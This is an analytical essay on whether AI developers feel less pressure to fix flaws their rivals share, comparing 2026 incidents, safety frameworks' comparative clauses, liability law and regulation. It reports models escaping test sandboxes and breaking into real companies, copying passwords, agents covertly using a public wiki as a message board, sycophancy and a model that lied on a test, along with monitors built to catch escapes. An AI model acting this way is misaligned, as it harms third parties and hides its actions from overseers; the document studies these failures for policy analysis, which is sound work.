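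### Disclosure after a rival's failure

Of these events, Anthropic's review is the clearest evidence against the claim that knowing a flaw is shared lowers the pressure to fix it. Within two days of learning on July 21 that OpenAI's models had escaped, Anthropic had begun searching its own records and stopped its tests. The news helped uncover a hidden problem. Saying nothing and letting OpenAI take the blame would have been easier, which suggests that Anthropic did not mainly take comfort in its rival's failure. It may have acted out of concern for safety, out of fear that someone else would find the incidents first, or both.

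Anthropic still compared itself with OpenAI, even though both had failed. It praised OpenAI for publishing its report, then listed four ways its own case differed: it had found the incidents itself, its models had used an open connection, the fault was more operational than a matter of alignment, and its newest model had stopped. A month later, after OpenAI and Meta had disclosed their own cases from Irregular's tests, Anthropic became more critical of itself and said the incidents also reflected two faults in its models: reasoning their way to a convenient conclusion and taking reckless actions to complete a narrow task.

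By then, Anthropic had also built a monitor that blocks a model in real time if it tries to escape or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. It had asked outside testers of pre-release models with reduced safeguards to keep tests offline by default, confirm before every test that it was offline, and tell the model plainly what it must not touch. Much of Anthropic's other security work had begun in April, before any of the disclosures, but the company admitted that this work had overlooked tests run by outsiders.

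Google's silence is some evidence against the idea that sharing a flaw makes admitting it less damaging, though weaker evidence than it first seems. In early August, three rivals had just made admissions and Irregular was publicly taking responsibility for the fault, so it was an excellent time for Google to make its own. Google waited another six weeks, until a newspaper forced it to. It may still have expected an admission to be damaging, or it may have seen nothing to gain from one. Its stated reason for the silence was how Gemini had behaved, not what had happened at other companies.

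That reason shows how much the developers' standards differed. Anthropic's research model also stopped after realizing that its target was real, but Anthropic disclosed the case and said that the model had gone further than it should have. Google called similar behavior appropriate. Its rivals' earlier admissions had created an expectation of disclosure that Google didn't meet, and the press noticed. Sabin's article said the story mattered because Google was one of the few developers that hadn't disclosed such a breach, and The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) noted below its headline that Google hadn't thought public disclosure was necessary.

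OpenAI came closer to treating an incident's familiarity as a reason not to disclose it. Starting in mid-May, its agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki, which they used as a message board. OpenAI learned of this weeks before outside researchers published it in September. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI explained that it had considered the episode "similar to the ones we'd shared". A known kind of failure can go unreported in this way because it seems ordinary. But OpenAI was comparing the episode with its own earlier disclosures, not with its rivals' failures, so a company whose flaw no other company shared could have reasoned the same way.

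The excuse didn't work very well. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, put the weeks of silence in the headline. OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for disclosing such incidents and promised a framework within weeks.

### Three failures pinned on one company

If sharing a flaw protects developers, a company that fails alone should suffer more and fix the problem faster. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough comparison.

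On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, excessively flattering. Users posted examples of it praising terrible ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. Before the release, some of its testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company trusted its measurements and the users who seemed to like the new version. OpenAI faced little penalty beyond a few days of ridicule. It promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a release.

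This was an unusually easy fix because OpenAI could restore the previous version. That version still flattered people, as did other developers' models. Within days, OpenAI removed the extra flattery that made it look worse than its rivals, while the ordinary amount they all shared lasted much longer. The contrast fits the claim very well, but it also fits the simpler explanation that users found the extreme version annoying and the ordinary version pleasant. That would give OpenAI a reason to fix only the extreme version even without rivals.

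In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, into sexualized images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, around 23,000 of which appeared to show children. On January 9, X limited image generation on the network to paying subscribers, which critics saw as charging for the abuse. On January 14, it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

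By then Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain and California had opened investigations. The European Commission opened one later in January. None of the four developers had faced a response nearly as heavy over their agents' break-ins by the end of September. Yet the fix was still incomplete in February, when Reuters reported that its journalists could get Grok to make sexualized images of people even when they told it those people hadn't consented.

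Grok was also not quite the only chatbot with this flaw. WIRED had reported in December 2025 that people were using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures. This did little to protect Grok, which produced such images on a huge scale, posted them publicly and, like the Pinto, became the symbol of a wider problem.

In the third case, the US Commerce Department used export controls on June 12, 2026, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, including Claude Fable 5, which was only days old. The models returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the shutdown to an alleged jailbreak that worked on a narrow range of hacking requests. Anthropic opened its reporting channel for such jailbreaks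 and worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

Anthropic lost its best models for 19 days, a severe penalty for a kind of flaw that testers had found in every leading developer's models. It couldn't avoid the penalty by saying that its rivals had jailbreaks too. However, the case also fits the theory of banks that are too many to fail, since Anthropic's customers could still switch to a rival's models. The government also put pressure on OpenAI, though much more mildly. Lawfare reports that the company limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

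### What the comparison can support

Grok and Anthropic faced heavier penalties than the companies in the later test incidents, but developers were no slower to fix a problem when several of them shared it.

| Failure | First fix | Main consequences for the company |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | OpenAI began the withdrawal 3 days after release | Ridicule |
| Grok's sexualized images | X set its first limits after about 2 weeks | Two national bans and several investigations |
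| Alleged jailbreak of Fable 5 | The models returned after 19 days | Withdrawal of two models |
| OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI acted within a day of making the connection | A demand to preserve documents and a planned EU investigation |
| Anthropic's break-ins | Anthropic stopped its tests on the day it found the first signs | A planned EU investigation |
| Meta's break-in | Irregular had fixed the fault by August 6 | A letter from a senator's office |
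| Google's break-ins | Irregular had fixed the fault weeks before September 18 | Criticism of its silence |

The speeds are hard to compare because some problems were much easier to fix than others. OpenAI could restore an old version of GPT-4o, and Irregular could disconnect a test environment from the internet. Stopping Grok from making abusive images is harder if the feature must still edit harmless photographs, although X could have switched it off. A fast first step may also leave the underlying flaw in place, since disconnecting a test environment doesn't change what a model will do the next time it finds a way out.

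The severity of the harm and who the victims were probably explain more of the difference in penalties than whether developers shared the flaw. Grok produced images that publicly humiliated real, identifiable people, and many countries already had laws against such images. Most of the organizations that the agents broke into in Irregular's tests weren't named, and the two that Anthropic reached hadn't known that anything was wrong. Hugging Face, by contrast, was named and complained to the police, and the attack on it drew the strongest reaction of the four developers' break-ins.

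OpenAI's case came out first because it did enough damage for the victim to notice, although Anthropic's and Google's earliest break-ins had happened months before. The less noticeable incidents came to light only after someone looked for them. Later disclosures would therefore tend to involve milder incidents and draw milder reactions, even if nobody compared the developers. How the incidents were discovered also explains part of the growing delay before disclosure, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack and OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet for seven weeks.

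The Anthropic and Google cases are the most similar. Each company had models that broke into three organizations through the same contractor's mistake, and each knew by the end of July. But one of Anthropic's models copied passwords and reached several hundred rows of a company's data, while Gemini reportedly took nothing, so even these two cases differ in severity as well as timing. There are only seven cases, and several involve the same two companies, so one unusual decision by a regulator could reverse the pattern.

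## Company policies and laws that compare a developer with its rivals

The incidents of 2026 are too few to show how far a rival's failure excuses a developer. But several developers have stated in their safety frameworks when a rival's conduct could change what they require of themselves. These documents list the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and the safeguards it will apply to a model that has them. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) counted thirteen organizations with such frameworks. At least six of the frameworks stated or implied a comparative clause, which makes a developer's duties depend on what its rivals do.

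### What four developers allow themselves

| Developer and date of text | What triggers the clause | What the developer may then do | What it must publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's model has a "High" or "Critical" dangerous capability without comparable safeguards | Weaken its own safeguards for that capability, but keep them stronger than the rival's | An admission that it is doing so, and evidence that its safeguards are still stronger |
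| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with similar capabilities have weaker security | Protect its own model less strictly against theft | Nothing in the passages that Williams and colleagues reprint |
| Meta, February 2025 | A catastrophe could happen without Meta's model | Treat the model as below the "critical" risk threshold | Nothing in the passages that Williams and colleagues reprint |
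| Anthropic, July 2026 | The risk from the whole industry is high, but Anthropic thinks its own models add relatively little | Go on developing and releasing models | How its models and safeguards compare with rivals', how this affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it did to seek regulation |

OpenAI attached the most conditions. It promised to "rigorously confirm" that the risks had changed, and to weaken its safeguards only if this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause still drew immediate criticism (Fortune, 2025).

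In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but kept the argument that some safeguards benefit society much less unless the whole industry uses them.

Meta's threshold comes closest to rewarding a shared flaw. Suppose six developers' models could each give a terrorist the help needed to build a weapon. Under Meta's test, each developer asks whether the attack could happen without its own model. It could, because the terrorist could use one of the other five, so none of the six counts as critical. If only one model could help, it would count. Read literally, the test gets more lenient as more developers share the flaw, though Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies it in practice.

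### How Anthropic changed its starting point

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. In October 2024 it widened the exception. If a rival had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

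The February 2026 revision went further. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that Anthropic used to plan strong future safeguards that it could weaken if rivals didn't match them. It now plans weaker ones by default and will adopt the stronger ones if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, including those against chemical and biological weapons, which it promises to maintain whatever its rivals do. But it dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptably low.

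Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes three promises that depend on rivals. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace Anthropic's own researchers or double the pace of AI progress:

- If Anthropic is clearly the only developer that has such a model or will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
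- If every rival with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches their safety.
- If any rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a "significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Anthropic's promise to try to copy better safeguards weakens the claim that a shared flaw stays unfixed. Once one developer fixes the flaw cheaply, Anthropic has promised to try to do the same, much as one developer's improvement put pressure on the other four in the earlier five-developer example. But neither of its promises to delay applies when several developers have highly capable models and none can show that its model is safe. When everyone shares a serious flaw in this way, Anthropic promises only to try to copy any better safeguard that a rival has. An April revision (Anthropic, 2026) made explicit that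 the company may still pause, but the policy doesn't require it to.

### When one developer's restraint makes little difference

Anthropic defends the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and that the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine, in an interview quoted by PC Gamer, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

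How good this argument is depends on the flaw. Suppose that 300 people try to misuse a model and 40% succeed, whichever developer's model they use, for a total of 120 successes. One developer cuts its model's rate to 5%. If all 300 people know that the other models are weaker and can easily switch to them, 120 will still succeed, and the developer's spending will have prevented no misuse. If 100 of them stay with its model because it is the only one they know, successes fall to 85.

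According to Williams and colleagues, the developers' argument holds for misuse only if attackers know about the weaker model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using two models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, because different models can be good at different parts of a harmful task.

"Everyone else has the flaw too" is a reasonable argument about some jailbreaks, but a poor one about accidents caused by sycophancy, cheating or escapes. People who make bad decisions because a chatbot flattered them weren't looking for the weakest chatbot on the market, so a developer that makes its chatbot less flattering helps its own users regardless of what its rivals do. Fixing a model that might escape human control also helps regardless of what rivals do. If six such models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the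 chance that at least one of them does is 5.9%, and each developer that fixes its own model removes about a sixth of that danger.

### Whether developers can keep citing one another

Critics worry that developers will use one another's weak safeguards as an excuse until nobody has strong ones. Williams and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. One reckless developer could lead all the others to lower their safeguards quickly, or many small reductions could add up without anyone noticing. For example, if six developers each make two changes, and each change raises the total risk by 5%, the total risk ends up 80% higher, even though every developer can say its own changes made little difference.

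OpenAI's wording partly prevents this. Because OpenAI must stay safer than the rival it cites, two developers with the same clause couldn't take turns lowering their safeguards below each other's. Both could still lower them to just above the level of a third developer with no such rule. Meta's threshold has no similar protection, since all six developers in the terrorist example can cite one another at once.

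A developer would also need to know how good its rivals' safeguards are, and companies keep many of them secret. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not yet tell whether its own model had crossed one of its danger thresholds. Judging a rival's model would presumably have been even harder.

These clauses are mostly about rivals' safeguards rather than shared flaws. OpenAI's clause applies when a rival lacks comparable safeguards, and it lets OpenAI give up some of its advantage. It doesn't apply if one jailbreak works equally well on every developer's model. The reasoning also concerns how much harm a model adds, not how much blame its developer will get. So the clauses show that developers consider rivals when deciding what is safe enough, but they aren't evidence that developers feel less embarrassed by a flaw that everyone has.

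### Easier ways to lower the bar

OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced that it is using its clause. It may have had an opportunity to do so in July 2026, when FAR.AI's leaderboard showed that Grok and Gemini were far easier to jailbreak than OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models. Instead, OpenAI kept working on its safeguards. Outsiders might not know if Google or Meta had relied on a comparison with rivals.

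Anthropic doesn't seem to have needed its argument about rivals either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated all four catastrophic risks it covered low or very low, though with substantial uncertainty about new biological and chemical weapons. It based these ratings partly on how much risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This question suits a shared flaw, because nobody can answer it by pointing to rivals. Anthropic rated the risks low again in August, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi (2026).

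But Anthropic rates its own risk. If an argument about rivals plays a major part in its decision to go ahead, its board and the trust that helps oversee it must both approve the report. If Anthropic rates the risk as low, it needs neither the argument nor their approval. The blogger accepted the low overall ratings for now but found several of Anthropic's arguments overconfident. For instance, Anthropic relied partly on its monitoring, which had failed to notice that its models were breaking into real companies.

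Developers have also found ways around their rules that have nothing to do with rivals. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes three cases:

- In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "High" rating for hacking ability. Its framework seemed to require safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods.
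- The same month, Google released an upgraded Gemini mode that more than doubled an earlier model's score on a reasoning test. It had promised new risk evaluations after any major improvement, but at first pointed to those for the older model. When asked again, it said it had done more tests.
- In August 2025, xAI said it wouldn't release a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a certain test. A week later it released one that lied 71.9% of the time, explaining that the limit didn't apply to a model for writing code.

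None of the three companies defended itself by pointing to a competitor. The comparative clauses therefore seem less important than their critics fear, because a company that wants to release a model can reinterpret its own rules without proving anything about a competitor's. Rivals may still matter indirectly. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, said the old version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could have meant slowing down while competitors kept building. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result.

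Some developers have held back models even though rivals might overtake them. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities. Anthropic said it had no plans to release an internal model that was somewhat more capable than its best public one. OpenAI's delay is the clearer counterexample, since Anthropic may have built its model only for internal work.

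### Failing grades for everyone

If public criticism of the whole industry worked, one would expect better marks after every company had done badly. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index offers a rough test, because it gives every company low marks for existential safety, meaning its plans to prevent AI from escaping human control or causing a similar catastrophe. These are the overall grades for the three leading companies, along with the best existential safety grade that any company received:

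| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Best grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | C+ | C | C− | D |
| December 2025 | C+ | C+ | C | D |
| July 2026 | C+ | C | C | D+ |

A year after every company had received a D or worse for existential safety, the best grade had risen by one step. That rise is too small to count as a response to the criticism, since a change in the reviewers or questions could easily have produced it. The lack of progress doesn't show that sharing the failure caused it, because no company failed alone for comparison. Preventing an advanced AI from escaping control may also be too hard to solve in a year.

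METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of twelve published policies included conditions for halting a release. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause, according to the index's reviewers, who called this "moving the goalposts" and whose findings were reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Williams and Freund had worried in the spring that other companies would use Anthropic's 2026 revision as an excuse. The reviewers' findings fit that worry, but OpenAI had added its comparative clause almost a year before the revision, so the revision can't have prompted all of the changes.

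Companies can still compete over their rank in the index. Between the last two editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Companies showed little interest in the institute's survey at first, but five of the nine answered it in 2026. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that this "shows that they care" and that the survey was affecting companies' internal discussions. He has an interest in saying so, and companies can answer a survey more easily than they can make a model safe.

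The institute isn't neutral either. It has long campaigned for drastic action against catastrophic risks from AI, and its reviewers include prominent researchers who share its concerns. Mistral, which received a failing grade, objected that the index penalizes companies whose models anyone can download and modify. A different panel might have given higher grades, but this would affect the trend less than the grades themselves, as long as the panel's standards stayed the same over time.

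### Tugboats without radios

Courts have long held that a company can be negligent even if its competitors were just as careless. In March 1928, the tugboats T. J. Hooper and Montrose were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a storm sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio. Other tugs had received the weather forecast and taken shelter, and the court that heard the case thought these two would have done the same if they had heard the forecast.

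In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court ruled that two tugs without working radios were unseaworthy and their owners liable, even though few tug companies supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt "new and available devices", as it had been with radios, which were cheap, and that courts must decide for themselves what is required. He added that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

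A developer could therefore lose a lawsuit over a flaw that every rival's model has. Hand also pointed out that some tugs had radios and some didn't, so there was no settled custom. Similarly, FAR.AI found that some developers were already using known defenses against the weaknesses in its tests. Once one developer fixes a flaw, it is harder for the rest to say that nothing could be done. Even with a flaw that nobody knows how to remove, such as prompt injection, a court could ask whether it was reasonable to release an agent that had it.

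The injured person usually has to prove that the company's carelessness caused the harm, which can be difficult if another developer's model would have done the same thing. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of a worker who breathes asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would be enough to make him ill. Each mine's operator can argue that the worker would have become ill without the exposure at that mine. Some courts would still hold all five operators liable. If courts took the same approach to AI, developers couldn't escape liability by using the reasoning behind Meta's threshold.

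A comparative clause might even hurt a developer in court. If a company installs a safeguard and then weakens it because a rival has none, it would struggle to argue that it didn't foresee the danger.

### Rules that apply whatever rivals do

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable models, and developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. The code lets a developer compare its model with another, but mainly with one whose risks are acceptable. A developer can skip independent outside testing for a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have passed the code's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the code came out. The developer must also know the reference model in detail, so in practice it will usually have to choose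 one of its own.

Under this rule, no developer benefits from a rival's failure. Its weakness is the exception for older models, which probably all had the same kinds of jailbreaks. A developer can't use an older model as a reference if there is good reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable, but people may disagree about whether a well-known shared flaw is such a reason. The code is less clear about other comparisons. Williams and colleagues think it lets developers consider rivals' openly downloadable models when deciding how well to protect their own models from theft, but they aren't sure whether it allows similar reasoning about other safeguards.

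California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires every large developer of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that breaks its own framework can't excuse itself by showing that its rivals broke theirs. But the law lets each company decide how strict its framework is. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance document. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, with no binding safeguards attached to its levels of risk. OpenAI also wrote a separate document for the California and European rules, though it says its original framework remains the foundation of its approach.

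SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, while the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. When Gallagher wrote, Anthropic was reportedly earning nearly $20 billion a year. At that rate, it would earn $1 million about every 26 minutes, and the Commission's maximum fine would be about $600 million. The Commission's planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic may show whether it is willing to impose such fines.

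For now, laws like these replace only part of the reputational pressure a developer loses when its rivals share a flaw. SB 53 covers catastrophes, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The European code covers a wider range, including harmful manipulation, but it too is meant for large-scale risks. A chatbot that flatters its users or an agent that cheats on its work will usually fall outside both. Customers' opinions matter most for flaws like these, so a loss of reputational pressure would do the most harm there.

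The newest American rules are voluntary. AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

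Because the same deadlines apply to all six companies, none of them falls behind the other five by complying. This answers the developers' main objection to acting alone, at least among those six. But the accord doesn't have the force of the 1966 US car safety law, and the chemical industry's Responsible Care program showed how little a voluntary code can achieve when nobody enforces it. Outside auditors would improve on that program's early years, when companies assessed themselves.

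Much will depend on who writes the minimum standards. Gallagher argues that auditing is of little use if companies write the rules, and suggests copying accounting, where an independent board sets the standards and a government agency oversees the board. She also reports the view of the policy writer Dean Ball that AI is changing too fast for officials to set good technical standards. If the standards describe what all six companies already do, an auditor could approve a model with a flaw they all share. If the standards are based on the best defense any of the six has shown to work, the other five will have something to fix.
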